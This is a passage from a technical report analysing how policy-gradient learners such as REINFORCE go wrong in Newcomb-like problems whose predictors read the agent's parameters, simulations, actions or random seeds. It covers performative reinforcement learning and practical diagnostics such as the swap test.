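$$5t = \frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{1-p} + 2\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

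| $p$ | Expected return | $t$ | Steps at $\eta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 0.97 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.66 | 266 |
| 0.01 | 5.05 | 21.6 | 2,164 |

The return falls from 7.5 towards 5, quickly at first and then very slowly, because a policy that almost never one-boxes changes little from one update to the next. An agent that followed the true gradient would trace the same curve upwards and reach $p = 0.9$ at $t = 2.66$.

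The curve is just as flat at the other end, so a short training run that seems to preserve one-boxing is weak evidence that a longer one will. Suppose an agent trained to imitate human players one-boxes 99 times in 100 and earns 9.95 per round. After 500 updates at a learning rate of 0.01, it still earns about 9.93, a difference that would be hard to see in a training log. Its earnings fall to 7.5 after 2,164 updates and to 5.5 after another 266.

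*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives an equation of the same form for REINFORCE learners that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each learner's policy has a separate parameter for each action, which doubles the speed of learning. In the paper's version of the game, cooperating earns $b$ against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while defecting earns $b+c$ and $c$, respectively. Setting $b = 10$ and $c = 5$ gives the payoff table of the running example, with another player in place of the predictor. The paper proves that, on average, a population of these learners drifts to pure defection if players always keep their partner or always draw a new one at random.

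The two cases have different causes, though. In Russell and colleagues' model, the other players do not respond to any one learner's parameters, so each learner estimates its own gradient correctly, and the population does badly because every learner follows its own gradient. The running example has a single learner, and its estimate is wrong. Russell and colleagues also study rules under which partners stay together only if both cooperated, or only if both defected. Cooperating in one round then tends to bring a more cooperative partner in the next. REINFORCE can measure this benefit because the benefit follows from a sampled action, and cooperation can grow if the players differ enough.

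### A falling return as a warning sign

If a learner takes a small step $\eta g$, the expected return changes by approximately $\eta\,g\cdot\nabla J$. When $g$ is the true gradient, this is $\eta\,\|\nabla J\|^2$, which cannot be negative. Small steps along accurate gradients therefore should not lower the expected return. In the running example the change per step is instead

$$\eta\cdot\big(-5p(1-p)\big)\cdot 5p(1-p) = -25\,\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

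or about $-0.016$ at $p = 0.5$ with a learning rate of 0.01. A single round's return has a standard deviation of about 5.6 there, so nobody would notice one such step. With 100 rounds per update, the fall from 7.5 to 5.5 over 266 updates is easy to see.

Returns fall during training for many ordinary reasons, and most are easy to rule out. If the steps are too large, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps should shrink the fall. If a gradient term is missing, the same change should leave the curve plotted against $t$ almost unchanged. Larger batches reduce noise. If the environment is drifting on its own, the return will change even while the engineer holds $\theta$ fixed. The engineer should also check that the plotted return is the quantity the learner is maximising, since a penalty for moving away from a reference model can lower the raw reward while the penalised objective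 rises. If the return still declines steadily after these checks, the two main remaining explanations are a bug in the gradient code and an environment that responds to $\theta$ directly.

The absence of a decline proves much less. With $M = 4$ and $K = 5$, the return rises throughout training even though the predictor still reads $p$ and the estimate still omits the response term.

### Better estimates of the wrong quantity

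Reducing the noise in the gradient estimate does not correct its sign, though an engineer who sees a policy get worse will probably try that first. At $p = 0.5$, one-boxing earns 5 and two-boxing earns 10, so the policy earns 7.5 on average and the advantages are $-2.5$ and $+2.5$. Multiplying each advantage by its score gives $-2.5\times 0.5$ for one-boxing and $2.5\times(-0.5)$ for two-boxing. Both products are $-1.25$, so the estimate is the same whichever action is sampled, while the true gradient is $+1.25$.

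| Estimator at $p = 0.5$ | Average | Standard deviation in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Return times score | $-1.25$ | 4.5 |
| Return minus a baseline of 7.5, times score | $-1.25$ | 2.5 |
| Exact advantage times score | $-1.25$ | 0 |

With raw returns, a quarter of all rounds push the policy towards one-boxing. These are the rounds in which the agent one-boxes and finds the box full. When each update averages over 100 rounds, only about three updates in a thousand push the policy that way. With a perfect critic, the learner moves towards two-boxing after every round, whichever action it took. This calculation assumes that the critic fits data from the current policy; a critic trained on data from many past policies can behave differently.

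A natural policy gradient makes the decline faster. It rescales the gradient so that step size reflects how much the action probabilities change. In the running example, this removes the factor $p(1-p)$, so $\theta$ falls at a constant rate of 5 per unit of $t$. Starting from $p = 0.5$, the learner reaches $p = 0.1$ at $t = 0.44$ instead of $t = 2.66$, and the long plateau near $p = 1$ disappears.

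An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, stops the decline partway. With a bonus of weight $\beta$, the learner settles at $\theta = -5/\beta$, whereas the policy that maximises the reward plus the bonus is at $\theta = +5/\beta$. For $\beta = 5$, the learner settles at $p = 0.27$ and the maximum is at $p = 0.73$. A very large bonus brings both values close to $p = 0.5$, but only because the reward then has little influence on the policy.

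### Less accurate predictors

A predictor need not read $p$ exactly to cause this failure. In the variant that Aryal and colleagues study, with 10 and 1 in the two boxes and a predictor that reads $p$ with accuracy $c$, the expected return is

$$J(p) = 10\big[(2c-1)p + (1-c)\big] + (1-p),$$

with a slope of $20c - 11$ per unit of $p$, which is positive above the threshold of 0.55. The forecast is still independent of the sampled action given $p$, so two-boxing still earns exactly 1 more than one-boxing, and the estimator averages $-1$ per unit of $p$ at every accuracy.

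| Accuracy $c$ | Estimator | True slope | Always one-box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $-1$ | $-1$ | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | $-1$ | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | $-1$ | $+4$ | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | $-1$ | $+9$ | 10 | 1 |

The estimator is correct only at $c = 0.5$, where the predictor guesses at random. The policy follows the same path in all four rows, so plotting $p$ over time doesn't distinguish the predictors, but plotting the return does. Every learner that starts at $p = 0.5$ earns 5.5 at first. Its return then rises to 6 if $c = 0.5$, stays level if $c = 0.55$, and falls to 1 if $c = 1$.

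Aryal and colleagues' own agent picks the better policy on both sides of the threshold. It calculates the expected reward of each value of $p$ in a list of candidates, taking the predictor's reaction into account, and chooses the best. This avoids the problem because the agent compares policies rather than actions.

Accuracy here means how closely the forecast tracks $p$. The calculation changes if the predictor has information about the action the agent actually draws.

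### Predictors with a threshold

Suppose the predictor fills the box exactly when $p$ is at least 0.5. In the running example, the expected return becomes

$$J(p) = \begin{cases} 5(1-p) & \text{if } p < 0.5,\\ 10 + 5(1-p) & \text{if } p \ge 0.5.\end{cases}$$

The best policy is $p = 0.5$, which earns 12.5. It one-boxes just often enough for the predictor to fill the box and also collects the sure 5 the rest of the time. Always one-boxing earns 10.

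The derivative is $-5$ per unit of $p$ everywhere except at the jump, and the estimator also averages $-5$. As with Nozick's stipulation, the response term is zero away from the jump, so adding it would change nothing. If a learner starts at $p = 0.9$, its return climbs from 10.5 to almost 12.5. Then one ordinary update carries $p$ below 0.5, and the return drops to about 2.5 before climbing again towards 5. The warning sign is a single sudden drop between two stretches of steady improvement, which an engineer could easily mistake for a crash in the environment.

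Real predictors may be smoother than this. Bell and colleagues note that extracting exact action probabilities from an agent's source code may be infeasible, but that a predictor can always estimate them by running the code repeatedly, which makes the environment respond continuously to the policy. Even then, a gradient method can move away from the best policy. If the predictor fills the box when the agent one-boxes in at least half of 100 test runs, the best policy is near $p = 0.61$ and earns a little under 12. The response term is large when $p$ is close to 0.5 and almost zero elsewhere, so below roughly $p = 0.38$ the full gradient still points towards two-boxing.

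### A case where the missing term does no harm

Whether the omission matters depends on the payoffs. Bell and colleagues describe a coordination game in which both players get 2 if they both choose $a$, 1 if they both choose $b$, and nothing if they differ. The opponent draws its action from the agent's own policy, so it reads the agent's parameters just as the predictor does. Let $q$ be the probability of $a$. Choosing $a$ earns $2q$ on average and choosing $b$ earns $1-q$, which gives

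$$J(q) = 2q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

The true slope with respect to $q$ is $6q - 2$. The estimator averages $2q - (1-q) = 3q - 1$, which is half the true slope. A score-function learner therefore moves in the right direction at every $q$, and doubling its learning rate would make up the difference. If it starts below $q = 1/3$, it settles on $b$ and earns 1 instead of 2, but true gradient ascent would do the same.

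The running example is also a game against a copy of the agent, since the forecast has the same distribution as a draw from the policy. Raising $p$ makes both the agent and its copy one-box more often, but the estimator measures only the effect of the agent's own change. If the payoff stays the same when the agent and its copy swap actions, the two effects are equal and the estimator gives half the true gradient on average. The coordination game has this symmetry because a mismatch gives 0 either way. Newcomb's problem lacks it, since an agent that two-boxes when the forecast was one-boxing gets 15, while an agent that one-boxes when the forecast was two-boxing gets 0.

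### Ratifiable resting points

Bell and colleagues prove that learners which estimate action values can settle only on ratifiable policies if two conditions hold. The agent must become greedy in the limit, meaning that it ends up taking only actions with the highest estimated value, and its estimates must converge to the true action values whenever the policy converges. Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA meet the second condition if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the agent tries every action infinitely often, and its learning rates are suitable. If an agent that met both conditions settled on a policy under which some other action was better, its estimates would eventually reflect that and it would move away from the policy.

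If the agent stops exploring, a weaker result holds: all the actions the final policy still uses must be equally good under that policy. Every policy that never randomises, including one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, passes this test trivially.

These theorems do not cover policy gradients, but a similar argument works for them. With one state and two actions, $\theta$ changes at an average rate of $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two action values. If $p$ settles strictly between 0 and 1, that difference must be zero, so the policy is ratifiable. If $p$ tends to 0 or 1, the action whose probability tends to 0 cannot be the better one in the limit, because if it were, small steps would have made it more frequent again. In the running example, this leaves only $p = 0$. In the coordination game, the ratifiable policies are $q = 0$, $q = 1/3$ and $q = 1$, and the learner moves away from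 $q = 1/3$ after any small disturbance.

The argument uses average updates. A noisy learner with large steps might, by luck, push $p$ so close to 1 that it stops sampling two-boxing, and then nothing would move it away from one-boxing. This matches the weaker result about agents that stop exploring.

The argument also holds only if the environment responds continuously. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), a paper on causal decision theory (CDT), gives a counterexample in which an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes or buy nothing. If a predictor expects the agent to buy one box, it puts $3 in the other. If it expects the agent to buy nothing, it puts $3 in a random box, and if it expects the agent to randomise, it leaves both empty. Suppose its forecasts are always right. A softmax policy always randomises a little, so the learner finds every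 box empty, correctly learns to stop buying and approaches the best possible return of $0. Yet never buying is not ratifiable, because under exactly that policy a random box is worth $1.50 on average and costs $1.

None of this guarantees that a learner converges. In Death in Damascus, an agent cannot converge if it usually takes its highest-valued action and explores at random less and less often. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which a softmax agent whose temperature falls slowly almost surely fails to converge. That proof relies on how the agent turns value estimates into probabilities as the temperature falls, so it does not apply directly to policy gradients.

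### Performatively stable and performatively optimal policies

Researchers in a separate literature study the same gap under other names. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments whose rewards and transitions change in response to the deployed policy. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best one in the environment it induces, with that environment held fixed. It is *performatively optimal* if no other policy earns more when each is evaluated in the environment it induces. In the running example, $p = 0$ is stable and earns 5, while $p = 1$ is optimal and earns 10. Chen and Huang (2025) point out in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality.

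Mandal and colleagues illustrate the gap with one state and two actions. If the policy takes the first action with probability $p$, that action pays $\tfrac12 - \epsilon p$ and the other pays $\tfrac12 + \epsilon p$, where $\epsilon$ is below $\tfrac14$. Never taking the first action is stable and earns $\tfrac12$ per step, while $p = \tfrac14$ earns $\tfrac12 + \epsilon/8$. The estimator's expected gradient with respect to $p$ is $-2\epsilon p$, whereas the true gradient is $\epsilon(1-4p)$. A policy-gradient learner that starts at $p = 0.5$ initially earns $\tfrac12$. Its return rises as $p$ falls to $\tfrac14$, then declines back to $\tfrac12$ as $p$ approaches 0, so comparing only the returns at the start and end of training would miss both changes.

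Their main method is repeated retraining, which deploys a policy, measures the environment it produces, finds the best policy for that environment, and deploys that one. In the running example, one round leads from any $p$ to always two-boxing. They prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds weakly enough to the policy and the objective includes a strong enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. They also bound how much worse the stable policy is than the optimal one, and the bound shrinks to zero as the environment's response does.

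These guarantees are of little use in Newcomb's problem, where the response is strong. In the running example, their condition requires a penalty weight above 240. At that weight the stable policy is $p \approx 0.49$, so it depends almost entirely on the penalty rather than the reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since retraining converges here without any penalty, though to the worst policy.

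Mandal and colleagues also prove that a form of gradient ascent converges, but it adjusts how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, rather than the policy's parameters. They caution that ordinary policy-gradient methods might not reach a stable point when the environment changes.

Later work by Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, addresses part of this. It studies several agents whose interests align in a particular way, a condition that a single agent meets trivially. They prove that if the environment's response is limited, policy gradient ascent and natural policy gradients get close to a stable policy at some point during training, with an error that grows with the response. For one version of the natural gradient, they also prove that the final policy converges to a stable one. In their experiments,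 natural gradients were more robust to the environment's response. In Newcomb's problem, that robustness only makes the agent two-box sooner.

Sahitaj and colleagues also bound how much an agent loses by staying at a stable policy instead of switching to a better one. In the running example, the bound is 10 and the actual loss is 5. The best policy in that game earns 10, so the bound rules out almost no outcomes.

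In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) calls a policy locally stable if no small change to its action probabilities would improve it to first order while the environment stays fixed. This means the action term gives no direction of improvement. For a one-step problem, local stability is the same as ordinary performative stability.

The local condition is weaker over many steps. In Mandal's example, an agent must survive a chain of steps, and the environment makes one of two actions risky throughout, whichever hurts the deployed policy more. With ten steps and a 20% risk each time the agent takes the bad action, an almost uniform policy survives about 35% of the time. An equal mixture of two such policies, one for each version of the environment, is locally stable because no small change helps on average. But always taking the same action would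 survive all ten steps in one version and 11% of the time in the other, an average of 55%, so a large change of policy would improve the mixture even with the environment held fixed.

Mandal analyses Hedge, an algorithm that multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its estimated value. With a single state, this amounts to a natural policy gradient. The mixture of policies that Hedge passes through approaches local stability even if the environment responds in jumps, but the individual policies need not settle. In another of his examples, one action succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$ while the policy takes it less than half the time, and with probability $\tfrac12 - \epsilon$ otherwise. All other actions succeed half the time. A learner with small steps raises the action's probability past one half, then keeps crossing that threshold in both directions. It succeeds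 about half the time overall, whereas a policy that stayed just below the threshold would succeed with a probability of nearly $\tfrac12 + \epsilon/2$.

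## Finding out what the predictor reads: parameters, simulated runs, actions or random seeds

The score-function estimator has the wrong sign in the running example because, at a given $\theta$, the forecast is independent of the action the agent draws. Some equally accurate predictors lack this property, and against them plain REINFORCE learns to one-box. An engineer who corrects the gradient without checking which kind of predictor the agent faces may break a learner that was working.

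### What counts towards an action

Let $m_1$ be the average return of one-boxing rounds at the current $\theta$, and $m_2$ the average return of two-boxing rounds. Return times score averages $p(1-p)(m_1-m_2)$, so per unit of $p$ the estimator measures $m_1-m_2$. The expected return is $J = p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_2$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = (m_1-m_2) + p\,\frac{dm_1}{dp} + (1-p)\,\frac{dm_2}{dp}.$$

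The estimator credits an action with whatever varies with it while $\theta$ is fixed, whether or not the action caused the variation. It includes the full effect of a forecast made an hour before the action if the forecast tends to match the action. It leaves out the effect of a forecast that depends on $\theta$ but doesn't vary with the action while $\theta$ is fixed. If the average return from each action stays the same when $\theta$ changes, the last two terms are zero and the estimator is correct.

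To apply this to a predictor, we only need the probability of a full box in one-boxing rounds and in two-boxing rounds.

| Predictor | Full box when one-boxing | Full box when two-boxing | Estimated slope in $p$ | True slope in $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter-reading | $p$ | $p$ | $-5$ | $+5$ |
| Simulating | $p$ | $p$ | $-5$ | $+5$ |
| Action-reading, accuracy $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | $1-\alpha$ | $20\alpha-15$ | $20\alpha-15$ |
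| Seed-sharing | 1 | 0 | $+5$ | $+5$ |

A *simulating predictor* runs the policy once with its own fresh randomness and fills the box if the simulated agent one-boxes. The simulated action is an independent draw from the same policy, so the result is the same as for a parameter-reading predictor, even if the simulating predictor never reads $\theta$ or computes a probability. REINFORCE omits the score of the simulated action. A designer could add that score if the environment records the action.

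Bell and colleagues describe a predictor of this kind with many runs in a footnote, where they suggest estimating action probabilities by sampling. Using several runs changes the true slope but not the estimated one. If the predictor simulates the agent three times and predicts the majority action, the box is full with probability $3p^2-2p^3$. The estimator still averages $-5$ at every $p$, while the true slope is $60p(1-p)-5$, which is $+10$ at $p=0.5$ and negative near 0 and 1. The best policy one-boxes about 91% of the time and earns 10.2 on average. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, similarly finds that a player may do best to randomise if the predictor relies on several somewhat unreliable simulations.

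An *action-reading predictor* forecasts the sampled action and is right with probability $\alpha$ for either action. One-boxing averages $10\alpha$ and two-boxing averages $15-10\alpha$. Neither average depends on $p$, so the estimator gives the true slope, and the learner one-boxes if $\alpha$ is above 0.75. In this version, the agent can't randomise in a way that the environment fails to predict, and Bell and colleagues set it aside as an ordinary decision process.

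A *seed-sharing predictor* reads both $\theta$ and the agent's random numbers. Suppose the agent draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and one-boxes if $u<p$. The predictor makes the same comparison with the same $u$, so its forecast always matches the agent's action. Raising $p$ changes the forecast only in rounds where the action changes too. One-boxing rounds therefore earn 10 and two-boxing rounds earn 5 at every $p$.

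The parameter-reading, simulating and seed-sharing predictors all give $J=5+5p$, so an engineer could not tell these predictors apart by comparing only the average returns of different policies. However, REINFORCE moves away from the best policy against two of them and towards it against the third.

### Accuracy does not identify the predictor

An action-reading predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ fills the box with an overall probability of

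$$\alpha p+(1-\alpha)(1-p) = (2\alpha-1)p+(1-\alpha).$$

Aryal and colleagues use this same rule for a predictor that reads the policy. At the same stated accuracy, their predictor and one that reads the action fill the box equally often against every policy, and every policy earns the same against both. With their prizes of 10 and 1 and an accuracy of 0.9, the true slope is $+7$ for both predictors, but the estimator averages $-1$ against the policy-reading predictor and $+7$ against the action-reading one.

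*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes another such case, a 75% accurate predictor that simulates the agent half the time and otherwise flips a coin. Against agents that never randomise, it has the same record as an action-reading predictor with $\alpha=0.75$, with the opaque box full for three in four one-boxers and one in four two-boxers. With prizes of a million and a thousand, the true slope is $+499{,}000$ for both predictors. A REINFORCE learner that randomises gets an average signal of $+499{,}000$ from the action-reading predictor but $-1{,}000$ from the one that simulates.

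The difference shows up when one looks at a randomising agent's two actions separately. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the two sides of the old dispute describe different games. In one game, the forecast matches the choice with accuracy $\alpha$ whichever choice the player makes. In the other, the player's choice is independent of the forecast. They prove that if $\alpha$ is above one half, both descriptions can hold only for a player who never randomises. Independence requires a one-boxing forecast to be equally likely after either choice, but its probability is $\alpha$ after one-boxing and $1-\alpha$ after two-boxing.

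A parameter-reading predictor therefore can't be equally good at forecasting both actions of a randomising agent. At $p=0.9$ in the running example, it is right in 90% of one-boxing rounds, 10% of two-boxing rounds and 82% of rounds overall. An engineer who records only the overall figure loses the two separate rates, which are what matter. Wolpert and Benford conclude that accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox. That may be fair as a comment on the philosophical dispute, but accuracy matters to a learner facing an action-reading predictor, because $20\alpha-15$ changes sign at $\alpha=0.75$.

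Even accuracy broken down by action can be misleading if the data come from several policies. Neal imagines a population in which half the players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor has access to each player's group but not to the player's random draw. It predicts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second. Over the whole population, it is right for 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, the same as an action-reading predictor with $\alpha=0.8$.

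With the running example's payoffs, one-boxers in the pooled data average 8 and two-boxers 7, so one-boxing appears better by 1. Within each group, however, two-boxing earns 5 more: 15 against 10 in the first, where the box is always full, and 5 against 0 in the second. One-boxing appears better in the pooled data only because players who one-box more often also find more full boxes. An engineer who pools logs from different stages of training can make the same mistake, because $p$ was different at each stage. To compare the actions correctly, the engineer has to use rounds from a single frozen policy.

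Neal also discusses predictors that sort players into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and forecast that each player will do what most people in the category do. For an AI system, the category might be the developer or the model family. If the forecast depends only on that label, changing the agent's $\theta$ doesn't change it. The true slope and the estimator's average are then both $-5$, and two-boxing is the better policy for that learner. A predictor can therefore have a good record across many agents without responding to the parameters of any one of them.

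### The 2016 SARSA experiment

In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) trained SARSA, a value-based learner, on a version of Newcomb's problem and found that it learned the equivalent of one-boxing. This seems to conflict with everything calculated so far for parameter-reading predictors, so we should work out what their predictor read.

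In their story, a robot decides whether to repair an undersea oil leak, and the forecast is about whether a human in a small submarine will repair another leak. If the robot repairs its leak, it loses 2,000 when the forecast is that the human will repair theirs and 4,000 when the forecast is that they won't. If the robot does nothing, it loses 1,000 in the first case and 3,000 in the second. A favourable forecast is therefore always worth 2,000, and doing nothing always saves 1,000. Repairing corresponds to one-boxing, and the payoffs are the running example's multiplied by 200, plus a constant.

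The paper describes its accuracy parameter as "a fixed cooperation or prediction probability". In the expected-utility formulas, this is the probability $\alpha$ that the forecast matches the action the robot actually takes, so repairing averages $2{,}000\alpha-4{,}000$ and doing nothing averages $-2{,}000\alpha-1{,}000$. The difference is $4{,}000\alpha-3{,}000$, or $200\times(20\alpha-15)$, which is the formula for an action-reading predictor, with the same threshold of 0.75. The phrase could also mean that the human repairs with a fixed probability whatever the robot does, but then doing nothing would be better by 1,000 at every value of the parameter.

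The SARSA agent took a random action 10% of the time, and Meyer and colleagues averaged its behaviour over 50 runs of 10,000 steps each. The agent learned not to repair when $\alpha$ was close to zero and to repair when $\alpha$ was high. Near 0.75 it chose more or less at random, as expected, since both actions are worth the same there. A second learner, which used plain averages of past payoffs, followed the expected-utility solution even more closely.

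The experiment confirms that an unmodified learner can find the better action when the forecast tracks the action. It is not evidence about predictors that read the policy. With such a predictor, under every fixed policy, doing nothing would average 1,000 more than repairing, however accurate the predictor was.

### Random numbers that someone else can compute

Most programs draw pseudo-random numbers, which a formula generates from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who has $\theta$ and the seed, and draws the random numbers in the same order, can compute the agent's next action exactly. Neal mentions a similar case in humans, where a player one-boxes if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The choice seems random to a player who hasn't done the sum, but a predictor that simulated the player's thoughts in detail might predict it correctly every time.

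A predictor that is always right must have this kind of information unless the agent is deterministic. If the forecast is independent of the draw, the predictor's best strategy is to name the more probable action every time, which is right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. A claim of perfect prediction against an agent that randomises is therefore a reason to suspect a shared seed or some other link between the forecast and the action.

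*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies this distinction for two players, Alice and Bob. Bob sends a robot to act for him, and Alice can pay to analyse it. Under mixed-strategy simulation, which this report calls parameter-reading, Alice learns the robot's action probabilities. Under pure-strategy simulation, which this report calls seed-sharing, she learns the action it is about to draw. If the robot plays rock-paper-scissors uniformly at random, knowing the probabilities doesn't help her, but knowing the next action lets her win every game.

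Their trust game shows how much can depend on what the predictor reads. Alice may lend Bob's robot money. If she does and the robot cooperates, both gain 20. If it defects, Bob gains 100 and Alice loses 100. If she walks out, both get nothing. For simplicity, suppose Alice always analyses the robot first and can do so for free. If she learns its next action, she lends only when it is about to cooperate, so cooperating earns Bob 20 and defecting earns him nothing. A policy-gradient robot learns to cooperate, and the estimated and true slopes of Bob's expected payoff are both $+20$ per unit of the cooperation probability $q$.

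If Alice learns only $q$, she lends whenever $q$ is at least 5/6, the point at which she breaks even on average. While she lends, the robot earns 100 by defecting and 20 by cooperating, so its estimate is $-80$. As $q$ falls from 1 to 5/6, the robot's return rises from 20 to about 33. The next step takes $q$ below 5/6, and Alice walks out. Both actions then earn zero, so the estimate is zero and $q$ stops changing. Kovařík and colleagues let Alice choose whether to analyse the robot and make her pay if she does. They find that under mixed-strategy simulation the only equilibrium is for Alice to walk out, as she would if she could not analyse the robot, whereas pure-strategy simulation allows an equilibrium that is better for both.

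### Partial seed-sharing

A predictor may match the agent's random numbers in some rounds and not in others, for example because two programs start from the same seed and then drift out of step. Suppose it shares the seed with probability $r$ and otherwise simulates the agent with a fresh draw. The opaque box holds a prize $M$ when full, and the other box holds a sure amount $K$. In one-boxing rounds, the box is full whenever the seed is shared and with probability $p$ otherwise, so

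$$P(\text{full}\mid\text{one-box}) = r+(1-r)p, \qquad P(\text{full}\mid\text{two-box}) = (1-r)p.$$

These differ by $r$ at every $p$. One-boxing gains $Mr$ from the difference and gives up $K$, so the estimator averages $Mr-K$ per unit of $p$. The overall probability of a full box is $rp+(1-r)p=p$ for every $r$, so the true slope stays at $M-K$.

In the running example, the estimator is positive if $r$ exceeds 0.5. With prizes of 1,000,000 and 1,000, any $r$ above 0.001 is enough for one-boxing. This is equivalent to Neal's threshold for evidential decision theory, an accuracy of 0.5005, because an action-reading predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ makes a full box more likely by $2\alpha-1$ in one-boxing rounds than in two-boxing rounds, and $2\times0.5005-1=0.001$.

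With these prizes, sharing the seed in one round out of 500 changes the average signal from $-1{,}000$ to $+1{,}000$. The true slope is $+999{,}000$, so the learner moves in the right direction but about a thousand times too slowly.

Engineers often fix every seed in a test environment to make runs reproducible. If the environment creates separate random-number generators for the agent and the predictor but gives both the same seed, it may accidentally create a seed-sharing predictor. The learner then one-boxes throughout testing. If it keeps training after deployment against a predictor that has its weights but not its seed, the average update points towards two-boxing. The simplest precaution is to give the agent and the predictor different seeds and record both.

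### An old copy with the current seed

A shared seed can also make the estimator wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose the predictor keeps an earlier copy of the agent, never updates it, and runs it with the agent's current random numbers. The copy one-boxes if $u<0.5$, and the agent one-boxes if $u<p$. Half of all boxes are full whatever the agent's parameters are, so the expected return is

$$J(p)=5+5(1-p)=10-5p.$$

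The true slope is $-5$, and the best policy is to two-box always and earn 10.

At $p=0.5$, though, the agent and its old copy act identically in every round. The agent always earns 10 when it one-boxes, because the box is full, and 5 when it two-boxes, because the box is empty. The estimator therefore averages $+5$.

To see why this is wrong, suppose $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The agent now also one-boxes when $u$ is between 0.5 and 0.6. In those rounds the old copy still two-boxes, so the box is still empty and the agent gets nothing instead of 5. The estimator is wrong because it treats these added rounds as if they would go as well as the rounds in which the agent already one-boxed.

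The same error persists as the policy changes. When $p$ is above 0.5, the share of one-boxing rounds with a full box is $0.5/p$, and the estimator averages $5/p-5$. When $p$ is below 0.5, it averages $5p/(1-p)$. Both averages are positive, so the learner drifts towards always one-boxing from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. Its return falls from 7.5 at $p=0.5$ to 5 at $p=1$, half of what always two-boxing would earn.

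This predictor doesn't respond to $\theta$, so checking only whether it does would miss the problem. The estimator also requires either that the action be independent of the box's content given $\theta$, or that the content depend on $\theta$ only through the action. The old copy violates both conditions. Without the shared seed, the old copy would be harmless, because the estimated and true slopes would both be $-5$.

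### When the predictor pays in advance

Reward-to-go can hide the effect of an accurate predictor that pays before the agent acts. In the example where the customer deposits 10 before the agent decides whether to deliver at a cost of 5, the slopes per unit of delivery probability are as follows.

| What the customer reads | Slope from the whole return | Slope from reward-to-go | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
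| The delivery probability | $-5$ | $-5$ | $+5$ |
| The action, with accuracy 0.9 | $+3$ | $-5$ | $+3$ |
| The parameters and the seed | $+5$ | $-5$ | $+5$ |

OpenAI's *Extra Material*, from its introductory course on reinforcement learning, gives a full proof that one may drop past rewards. The assumption enters when the proof conditions on an earlier state, action and reward, and then takes the probabilities of the later action to be those of the policy. OpenAI illustrates this with someone who chooses each morning between jogging and going to work early, with equal chances. Knowing what happened later that day reveals the choice, but knowing only what happened before it leaves the chances at 50-50.

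This step fails when the customer predicts accurately. If the agent delivers with probability $p = 0.5$ and the customer's forecasts are right with probability $\alpha = 0.9$, then the probability of delivery given a deposit is 0.9, up from 0.5 without that information. The proof requires the product of deposit and score to average zero, but it averages $10(2\alpha-1)p(1-p) = 2$.

Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, derives reward-to-go without having to delete past rewards. He splits the objective into one term per time step and writes each reward as a function of the run up to that moment, so an earlier reward is never multiplied by the score of a later action. This relies on the same assumption as deleting past rewards, that rewards don't depend on later actions. An accurate customer violates it, because the deposit depends on an action that the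 run doesn't yet contain. Siboni also assumes that the start state and the transitions don't depend on $\theta$, which a customer who reads the delivery probability violates. His derivation thus separates two conditions that are easy to confuse under the word "causality".

The whole return and reward-to-go should produce the same average gradient unless past rewards carry information about later actions. An engineer can check this by computing both gradient estimates from the same log at a frozen $\theta$. In the example with 90% accuracy and $p=0.5$, the difference between the estimates averages 2 per round with a standard deviation of 2.9, so about 34 rounds are enough to put the average difference four standard errors from zero. If the estimates agree, the customer may still be reading the delivery probability, because that would cause the same error in both.

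### The swap test

An engineer can find out what a predictor reads by letting one policy act while showing the predictor another. Aryal and colleagues pass the policy and the sampled action to their environment as separate inputs, so the test needs only a small change in code like theirs. If the predictor loads a saved model, the engineer can give it a different file. A carmaker could perhaps change a careful car's markings so that other drivers mistake it for a more aggressive model.

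The engineer first freezes learning and picks two policies on either side of the one in question, here $p=0.4$ and $p=0.6$. The agent then plays a batch of rounds in each of the four combinations. Against a parameter-reading predictor in the running example, the box is full with the probability in the policy shown, and the agent collects the sure 5 as often as the acting policy two-boxes:

| | Predictor shown $p=0.4$ | Predictor shown $p=0.6$ |
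|---|---|---|
| Agent acts with $p=0.4$ | 7 | 9 |
| Agent acts with $p=0.6$ | 6 | 8 |

Increasing $p$ by 0.2 in the acting policy alone lowers the mean return by 1, so the action term is $-5$ per unit of $p$. Increasing it only in the policy shown to the predictor raises the mean return by 2, so the response term is $+10$. Increasing it in both raises the mean return from 7 to 8, so the true gradient is $+5$.

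Next, the engineer takes the two cells in which the acting policy is the same as the policy shown. Within each cell, the engineer subtracts the mean return of two-boxing rounds from that of one-boxing rounds. This within-run difference, $m_1-m_2$, is the quantity that the estimator averages, and computing it requires no extra data. Here it is $-5$, but the joint change gives $+5$, so the learner is moving the wrong way.

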